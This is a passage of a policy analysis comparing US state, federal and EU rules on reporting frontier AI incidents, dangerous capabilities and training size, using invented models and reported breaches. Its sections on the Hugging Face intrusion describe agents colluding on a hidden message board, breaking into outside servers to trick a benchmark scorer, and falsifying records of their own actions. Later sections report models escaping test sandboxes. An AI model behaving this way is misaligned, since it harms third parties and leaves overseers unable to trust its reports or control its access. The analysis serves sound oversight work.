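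Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four events. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports a signing event on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its requirements for safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois developers will therefore have to report incidents for a year before the state requires them to publish a framework.

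These laws and the FRONTIER Act all apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. California and New York require even small developers above that threshold to report incidents, but their penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty in those states starts at $1 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would apply to every frontier developer, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

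The bill would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting requirements in this area, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Trahan, one of the sponsors. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have to report more kinds of event if the House kept the list as introduced. But if the House restored the injury conditions while rewriting the bill, states would lose the power to set a stricter rule.

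The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, starts from the harm and asks much less about what the model was doing. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
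- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. The reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later.

One death is enough to meet the European definition, which does not list things the model must have been doing. The hospital attack would probably qualify whether or not the gang supervised Heron. A theft of weights would not meet the definition until some listed harm followed, but the code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including such thefts.

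### When the model was one cause among several

Most attacks have several causes, so it matters how much a model must have contributed for an incident to be reportable. In an invented case, five people release poison gas in a train station and seriously injure 60. They had a method from a textbook, chemicals stolen from a warehouse, a member with a chemistry degree, and a month of conversations with the model Heron. Police recover the conversations. More than 50 people are seriously injured, so whether the developer must report the attack depends on what Heron told the group.

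| What Heron did | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the method in the textbook | No report | No report |
| Solved a production problem that had stopped the group for weeks | Report | Report |
| Gave the same solution after the chemist had already found it | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Solved the problem, but another company's chatbot would have done so too | Report | Arguable |

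The textbook answer falls under an exception for information that anyone can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Heron). In the next version of the case, Heron's expert-level help with a chemical weapon removed an obstacle. That help was a material contribution, even though the stolen chemicals were just as necessary. When Heron's answer came too late, the help was still expert-level but contributed nothing to the injuries.

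The exception leaves out other AI models, so the developer can't excuse Heron by pointing to a rival's chatbot. If the group had used both, both companies might owe reports. The FRONTIER Act has the same exception, but it also requires that the help be "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from any public chatbot is publicly available. The same argument would also excuse Heron's own answers as soon as Heron was released. A court would probably reject it, but the drafters could prevent the dispute by adding "from a source other than a foundation model".

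The case is harder if Heron only saved time, and the chemist would have solved the problem alone a month later. The attack would still have happened, though probably to different people. None of the four American texts defines "materially contribute". California's standard jury instructions for negligence describe a similar idea, the "substantial factor", as one that is more than remote or trivial and need not be the only cause. If a court used that meaning, a month's head start on a chemical weapon would very likely count.

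New York's original act had a stricter test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of its activities that nobody could reasonably have prevented. A developer could easily have argued that poison gas in a train station was not a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. The amended act uses California's wording.

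The other events have different causal tests, which can produce odd results. Suppose the gas had injured only five people. If the group had used the public version of Heron, the developer would not have to report under the state laws. If the group had used a stolen copy, the developer probably would, because the theft resulted in bodily injury and the theft provision has no 50-person minimum. In Europe, five serious injuries would be enough in either case, provided that Heron at least indirectly led to them.

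The developer decides these questions first, and it has a reason to decide them narrowly, because its report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In the train station case, the company would have to write that its model materially contributed to 60 serious injuries. The state laws exempt these reports from public records requests, which reduces the legal risk of filing but doesn't remove it. New York's act eases the problem by preserving a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as letting companies that report separate what they controlled from what others did. The company must still report the incident, but it can dispute the blame afterward.

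### When the clock starts

All four American texts require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but their ordinary deadlines differ.

| Rule | Status | Ordinary deadline | What starts it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
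| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; effective January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; effective January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
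| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not law | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | Duty applies since August 2, 2025 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

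Suppose the attack on the train station happens on March 1. On March 6 the developer matches the suspects' names to an account and reads the conversations, in which the group thanks Heron for fixing the problem. The developer's chemists spend two weeks checking the advice and conclude on March 20 that it was correct.

In Illinois, the report is probably due on March 9. The reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief, even if no one at the company has drawn that conclusion yet, so postponing the judgment doesn't extend the deadline. New York's act has the same test but joins it with "or" to a "determination". A developer might claim that the March 20 determination gave it until March 23. The better reading is that the period starts with whichever comes first, because otherwise the reasonable-belief test would have no effect.

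California's deadline depends on what counts as discovering an incident. The report is due on March 21 if the developer discovered the incident by reading the conversations, but on April 4 if discovery means knowing that the event meets the legal definition. The European code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, so a developer that became aware of Heron's involvement on March 6 would have until March 21, or until March 16 if someone had died.

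The 24-hour rule could require a report before any of these dates. If one of the group were still free and had written to Heron about a second station, the incident would pose an imminent risk, and the developer would have to tell the police by March 7. California's ordinary deadline is by far the longest of the three states', but in that case it would have the same deadline as the others.

A company can meet a 72-hour deadline because the first report can be short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, and their reporting forms also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, but none of the three state laws requires it to. A company could report on March 9 that a user had discussed chemistry with Heron before an attack, find out on March 20 how much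 Heron had helped, and leave the first report as it was. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might force a correction if the first report had played down Heron's role. Otherwise, officials would have to know enough to ask for the new information.

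## Near misses, test behaviour and capabilities reported as incidents

The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report any "reportable activity" to the Commerce Department. The list of reportable activities includes several things that a model is able to do, even if it has not done them. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

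The table sorts the list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) by what triggers a report. The examples use an invented model called Heron.

| Reportable activity | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access | Event | Heron tries to reach the open internet |
| Theft of weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out | Event | A spy almost gets away with Heron's weights |
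| Ability to materially help cyberattacks on important systems | Capability | Heron breaks into a well-defended network in the lab |
| Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up AI research | Capability, shown by an event | Heron improves its own training code when asked only to tidy it |
| Ability to materially help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Capability | Heron guides a novice past a difficult step |
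| Serious harm that only luck prevented | Near miss | A gang's attack fails because of a power cut |
| Anything the Commerce Department adds by regulation | Either | |

### When a capability "occurs"

Heron's developer learned on May 4 that the model could break into well-defended networks. Whatever its title, this bill would require the developer to file a capability notice by May 11, 121 days before the gang locks the hospitals' records.

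The label makes the deadline ambiguous. The seven days begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability doesn't occur in the way a theft does. One could say it occurs when the model acquires it, perhaps at an unknown moment in training, or when a test reveals it. Either way the report is due on May 11, because the deadline depends on what the developer knows. But a developer that didn't want to report could argue that a capability occurs only when somebody uses it. On that reading, Heron's developer would not have to report until after the gang's attack began in August.

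A court would probably reject that argument. The bill covers abilities that "could" help an attacker, and it requires a report to describe the "incident, behavior, or capability", which treats the three as different things. The drafters could still remove the doubt by starting the seven-day period when a developer learns that a listed event has happened or that a model has a listed ability.

The bill would probably produce at least one capability notice for almost every model it covers. The Commerce Department would decide which models are covered, giving particular weight to whether a model can engage in reportable activity or presents a significant risk of doing so. A model would therefore often be covered because of an ability that its developer must then report. The exception is AI research, where the word "unprompted" could exclude most cases because companies usually ask their models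 to do the research.

The contents the bill requires in a report suit events better than capabilities. A report must give the date of discovery and any known attacker, method of attack or failed safeguard, but the bill doesn't list test results or working safeguards. The department could add these by regulation. Unlike the state laws, the bill requires developers to supplement their reports as they learn more.

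A developer might also worry that an early report would lead officials to delay a model's release. The bill bars any government from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, and keeps reports out of court, except in cases about the reporting duty itself. But agencies may use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. The bill does not make clear whether delaying Heron because of the May report would count as prohibited regulation or permitted mitigation.

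### Near misses and where the line falls

The near-miss item covers serious harm that was "reasonably likely" and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Suppose the gang is inside the hospital networks and about to lock the records when police arrest its leader over a stolen car. Heron's developer would have to report this if it found out. If the developer's own monitoring had caught the gang and closed its account, this item would not apply.

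This limit spares officials a report each time a filter blocks a dangerous request. It also leaves out cases they would probably want to hear about, such as an attack that got past four safeguards before the fifth stopped it. Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an event can count as a near miss no matter which barrier stopped it.

The gap matters less when the model itself misbehaves, because the bill's first item covers attempts. When Heron tried to reach the open internet on May 18, a firewall, not luck, stopped it. The developer would still have to report the attempt.

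*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) separates *hazards*, which are conditions of a system, from *incidents*, which are events that caused harm or could have. On this definition, a near miss is an incident and a dangerous capability is a hazard. This distinction is better than sorting by whether harm has happened, which would group near misses with capability notices because both warn of harm that hasn't.

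A practical test for an incident is whether it happened on a particular date, regardless of when anyone looked. Heron's attempt to reach the internet happened on May 18 even if nobody read the logs until July. Its ability to break into networks is a capability, and the only date attached to it is when testers found it. By this test, H.R. 9477 combines two reporting duties in one list, one for incidents and one for capabilities. This is reasonable for a law, but each duty needs its own starting point and contents.

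The same event can warrant both kinds of report. An agent that breaks into a real company has caused an incident and demonstrated its capabilities more convincingly than most tests could.

### Behavior during tests

Three of the American texts exclude some of what a model does during a test, but the exclusions differ widely. California's SB 53 has one only in its item on deceiving the developer, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. H.R. 9477 has one only in its item on evading oversight. It applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behavior and was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. The capability items have no exclusion, which makes sense because developers mostly discover capabilities through tests.

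The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has the broadest exclusion. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
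- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of these four kinds of incident requires harm. Unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the bill defines loss of control. But its exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" applies to all four kinds, and read literally it excludes even a test that kills 10 people. The exclusion also limits the Department of Homeland Security's power to order a shutdown, since the department must first find that a covered incident has occurred.

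The next table applies the three wordings to an agent built on an unreleased model.

| What the agent does | SB 53 (law) | H.R. 9477 (bill) | H.R. 9917 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides its commands in a test that instructs it to | Excluded | Excluded, unless it would probably do the same once deployed | Excluded |
| Hides its commands, unasked, in a test of hacking skill | Counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Counts | Excluded |
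| Breaks into an outside company during a test of hacking skill | Counts if it causes death or injury | Counts | Disputed |
| Hides its commands during ordinary internal work | Counts if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Counts | Not covered if the company doesn't offer the system to others |

There is a good case for excluding some test behavior from incident reporting. If testers spend a week trying to make a model lie and it lies 400 times, officials would learn little from 400 reports. Requiring them would penalize careful developers, because companies that tested less would file fewer reports. Testers also remove safeguards on purpose. In its first statement on the Hugging Face breach, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the evaluation without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products, to measure the most its models could do. A model's behavior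 under those conditions is weak evidence of what a customer could get it to do.

These arguments support a narrow exclusion for behavior that testers set out to provoke, but not for everything that happens during a test. A test of hacking skill is not an attempt to make the model attack strangers, and an attack does a stranger the same harm if it happens during a test. Companies also test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, so a broad exclusion would leave out the models that officials know least about. Since H.R. 9917 doesn't define "other structured testing", a developer could apply the phrase to much of its work on an unreleased model.

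OpenAI has moved toward this view. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company could monitor its tests closely, though, without telling the state what it found.

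The simplest repair to H.R. 9917 would be to exclude test behavior only when its effects stay inside the test environment.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The main sources on the July breach are two documents published on August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out the METR investigation.

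| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Agents' heavy use crashes the service; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board; tests of hacking skill resume and agents create a new board |
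| July 9 | An agent gets into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform |
| July 11–12 | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 13–19 | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, which connects the agents to Hugging Face |
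| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the company called METR's figure accurate. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data.

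Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were working on a hacking benchmark (a standard set of test problems) with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR concluded that many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had misunderstood the scorer, and by OpenAI's account they already had answers it would have accepted.

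The events before July were near misses, and nobody outside the company heard about them at the time. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Information about the May and June events comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR covered only June 26 to July 13 and excluded how the company had responded.

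### Which rules would have required a report

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Would a report have been due? | Deadline, counted from July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state; arguable | August 4 |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in effect | Same four events as California | None |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty in force | Unclear | "Without undue delay" |
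| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, as a loss of control | July 23 |
| H.R. 9477 | Bill | Yes, if the Commerce Department had covered the model | July 27 |
| H.R. 9917 | Bill | Probably not | August 4 |

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The main reason is that a loss of control must cause injury to be reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also cites the test exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, since the exclusion applies to tests for deception and OpenAI was testing hacking.

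California's deception item arguably did apply. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained falsified passages. No test had been designed to elicit this, and the item requires only a materially increased catastrophic risk, not an injury. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But the falsification was small in scale, the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff, and such behaviour is far from causing a catastrophe on the law's scale. The state's conclusion is defensible, but its official gave it 16 days before METR published the evidence on falsified records.

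The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9477 would have required a report, perhaps a much earlier one. Under both, the deadline starts when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief. If what the OpenAI team saw in late May was enough, a report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the attack. If the deadline ran from the July 5 security incident, H.R. 9477 would have required a report by July 12, when the attack was already under way. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that a few agents reaching the internet during training is a bug and not a loss of control. That argument would be weaker under H.R. 9477, which lists unauthorized access. The test exclusion would not help the developer either, since the May events happened in training.

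For the July events, OpenAI might argue under H.R. 9477 that what the agents did in a test was not "indicative" of how its products behave. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. But even if a guardrail had caught the attempt, the agents might still have made it. The argument would fail anyway, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit an escape.

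H.R. 9917's test exclusion would probably have spared OpenAI a report, but the bill could not have been written with this case in mind. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which another company's servers are not, and this gives some support to the argument that the agents had left the test. A developer could instead call the activity "other structured testing", which has no such condition. The bill's requirement that a company offer the system to others is a weaker defense for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as a pre-release model.

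In Europe, the answer may depend on whether the private data included personal information, because the intrusion could then breach fundamental-rights obligations. It is also unclear how far the AI Act's duties apply to an unreleased model.

No formal report under any of these rules is publicly known. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. The public knows as much as it does because OpenAI chose to publish more detail than it was required to, as Platformer points out. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

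### Other breaches during tests

Anthropic's clearest case shows why the word "solely" in H.R. 9477 matters. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, and also found a way to reach the wider internet. The bill's exclusion would probably cover the escape, which the researcher had asked for, but a developer would have to report the internet access, which the researcher had not requested. H.R. 9917 would probably treat both as structured testing.

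Engadget reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations. Meta later disclosed unauthorized access to outside systems too, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered neither company's breaches. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, outside organizations bore the consequences, which is what matters for reporting. Under H.R. 9477, the question would be whether the test was designed to make the model break out, as it would for OpenAI.

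According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures as of late July, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed none. The absence of a disclosure is poor evidence that no incident occurred. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed, and SB 53 didn't require a report of it either.

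## Notices tied to training size, a fixed schedule or a planned release

Proxy triggers rely on facts every developer knows, such as how much computation it has paid for and when it plans to release a model. A government can therefore hear about a model early without anyone at the company having to conclude that it is dangerous. Capability notices and incident reports, by contrast, depend on the developer testing its model and reading its logs. However, a notice based on a proxy may contain little information about whether the model is dangerous.

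Two more invented models show where such triggers go wrong. Shrike is a biology model that a small company trained on the genetic sequences of viruses, using 5 × 10^23 operations. It can redesign a virus to spread more easily between people. Dodo is a general-purpose chatbot that a large company trained using 2 × 10^26 operations, 400 times as many. A software fault fed it the same few web pages over and over, and it performs worse than free chatbots.

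### Training size under the 2023 executive order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. It defined these as large, general models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept its users from these abilities, a case that Google DeepMind's promise leaves out.

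Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, however, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company above that threshold had to report "on an ongoing basis" on its current and planned training, on who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and on the results of its red-team tests. Training size determined who had to report, but the report could contain the same evidence as a capability notice. No later federal rule has required companies to report as much.

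The order did not require companies to run those tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of whatever tests it had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events and self-replication. The order also set no deadline for reporting an alarming result.

The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster (a large group of linked computers) capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the government could have known where a very large training run was possible before anyone reported planning one. The order told the department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models.

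The reporting began in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some powers over private industry, and would not name the companies that had to report. Industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation, although the reporting duty gave officials no power to hold back a model. The duty ended when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

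The order would have covered Shrike because it set a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Shrike used five times that amount, but only a two-hundredth of the general threshold. The second threshold was a sensible fix for biology, but a small model built for hacking would still not have been covered. The order would also have covered Dodo, though with little harm. Its developer would have filed some paperwork, and officials could have seen from any test results it sent that they could ignore the model.

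### Training size under the EU AI Act

The EU's notice requirement is still in force. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The first route, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the "compute threshold condition", is a test of how advanced a model is, not of whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

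A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets this condition, or after it becomes known that the model will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The second starting point can make the deadline months earlier. Training a large model takes planning, and companies allocate the computing power in advance, according to the Act's explanation in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Under the Commission's guidelines, notice may be due before training ends, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If Heron's developer had set aside the computers for its training run on November 15, it could have owed a notice by November 29, six weeks before training began and 284 days before the gang locked the hospitals' records.

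A notice this early can't contain much. Developers have to supply their estimate of the computation and explain how they made it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. On November 29 the Commission would have learned that a company was about to train a very large model, but nothing about hacking. It would at least have known whom to question and which company would later have to report serious incidents to it.

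A developer can contest the presumption by sending "sufficiently substantiated arguments" along with its notice. It bears the burden of proving that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Because the arguments accompany the notice, a developer can't use them to delay it. Dodo's developer would eventually have an excellent case, since it could show that free chatbots beat its model. But its notice would probably have been due before the training run went wrong, when the company still expected a powerful model.

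Under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission may itself designate a model with systemic risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified. This helps when a developer hides a large training run. It would probably not help with Shrike, which is at one-twentieth of the training-size threshold and is hardly a general-purpose model, since it does only one kind of work.

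A fixed threshold also misses more models as time passes. If developers learn to use computing power three times as efficiently each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in just over two years. Somebody could then reproduce Heron's abilities without crossing the American threshold.

### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53 also uses training size, but only to decide which companies it covers. Developers whose models exceed 10^26 training operations and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their own models internally. A summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

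These summaries cover models the public cannot see. Officials could learn from a summary that a company's agents have unusual freedom inside its network, or that an unreleased model might get around human oversight. The act keeps the summaries out of public records and requires the office to limit access to staff who need it. A company therefore has less reason to leave bad news out of a summary than out of a public document.

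The office receives the company's own summary, though, and the act does not entitle it to the underlying assessment. It also receives nothing about risks the company never assessed. The act limits this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers the risks of internal use and penalizing them if they don't follow it. But a framework that promises only light assessments would still lead to thin summaries.

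The schedule can also delay urgent warnings. Suppose Heron's developer sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter. If it finished assessing the risks of internal use on May 20, the state would receive the summary on June 30, 71 days before the hospitals lost their records. If it finished on July 1, the state would not receive the summary until September 30, three weeks after the loss. Even the June summary might not mention the criminal gang's misuse of the model, because misuse of a public product is not a risk of internal use.

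OpenAI's July breach is closer to what the summaries are meant to cover. The company's staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, and on a three-month schedule at least one summary would have been due between then and late August. It is debatable whether agents in a training run count as "internal use". The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned the episode to the state.

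It is also hard for outsiders to tell which companies owe summaries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of January 26, 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known developers above California's computation threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test. Yet Anthropic has published a compliance framework for the law, so it evidently expects to be covered. Companies often do not disclose how much computation they used, and California's count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. From January 2027, when the state's Department of Technology makes its annual recommendations for changing these definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

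Shrike's developer would not have to report anything to California. The Legislature acknowledged this kind of problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. Dodo's developer would have to submit a short summary, but only if it used the model internally and assessed the risk.

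### Reports due at release

SB 53 requires a second document, a public transparency report, by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report's required contents depend on the company's revenue. A large developer has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller one need only give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the law's compute threshold, release it even if it were as dangerous as Heron, and publish a report that doesn't mention hacking.

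For a large developer, the report comes close to a capability notice. Heron's report would have to include the May 4 result if it formed part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, though the company could redact details to protect public safety or its trade secrets. Officials and the gang would both get the report on July 1, 70 days before the hospitals lost their records. The act does not require a company to tell the state anything in advance.

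The report is required only for models that a developer makes available for others to use. Giving a model to an outside company for testing does not count. The developer describes in its own framework when a change to an existing model is substantial enough to require a new report. A series of small upgrades could make a released model much more dangerous without requiring a new report.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a model report when they put a covered model on the European market. It describes the model, the developer's analysis of its risks, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Officials get more detail than California's public report would give them, without criminals seeing it too. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, according to PPC Land. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show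 compliance in another way.

### Access before release

All of these documents rely on the developer's own description of its model. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), instead directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers could give the government access to the model itself for up to 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes this as access before public release, but the order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", who may get the model before the public does. If Heron's developer planned to give the model to selected hospitals and banks on June 15, the government could have had access from May 16.

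A planned release sets the timing of the notice. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, regardless of training size. The test would very likely cover Heron, as a compute threshold would, but it would leave out Dodo, which a compute threshold would cover. It would also miss Shrike, because it does not measure biological ability.

Developers do not have to ask whether their models are covered, and those that take part can offer just a few days of access, since 30 days is the maximum. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House pulled a version on May 21, after the president reportedly worried about competition from Chinese models. The signed order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or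 approval of new models. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on November 10, would make the reviews compulsory. It was still a bill at the end of the month. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA their covered models before releasing them, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

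This goes well beyond notice, because a company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it could release the model. Officials would also find out for themselves what a model can do and depend less on the developer's testing. To keep Heron's July 1 release date, its developer would have to hand the model over by June 1, or by May 2 to allow for an extension. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an agency with too few testers might let dangerous models through.

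Mistakes about which models are covered would have worse consequences under this bill than under any of the reporting rules. If the Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, based coverage on training size, Dodo's release could be delayed by up to two months for a review of abilities it doesn't have. Shrike could reach the market with no review, even though biological weapons are among the dangers the NSA would look for.

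| Duty | Status in November 2026 | Shrike (dangerous, small) | Dodo (harmless, large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked | Caught, by the lower line for biology | Caught |
| EU notice | In force | Missed | Caught, but the developer can contest |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | In force | Missed | Caught if the developer assesses its internal use |
| SB 53 transparency report | In force | Missed | Caught if released |
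| EU model report | Voluntary code | Missed | Caught if released in Europe |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Missed | Not covered |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Depends on which models are "covered" | Depends on which models are "covered" |

### Do lawmakers wait for harm?

Incident laws in the United States mostly require reports only after something has gone wrong, but other laws require some earlier notice. Suppose Heron's developer is a large company that operates in both California and Europe and obeys every law in force in November 2026. In November of the year before the hospitals lose their records, the European Commission learns that a very large model is coming. California may learn something about internal risks on June 30. On July 1, ten weeks before the loss, anyone can read a summary of the dangerous test result.

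None of these dates depends on when the developer discovered the danger. On May 4, when the testers watch Heron break into the network, neither California nor the EU requires the company to tell anyone about the result immediately. If the company kept Heron for its own use, there would be no public report, and California would depend on the next quarterly summary. The arrangement that would have given US officials the model itself in May is voluntary.

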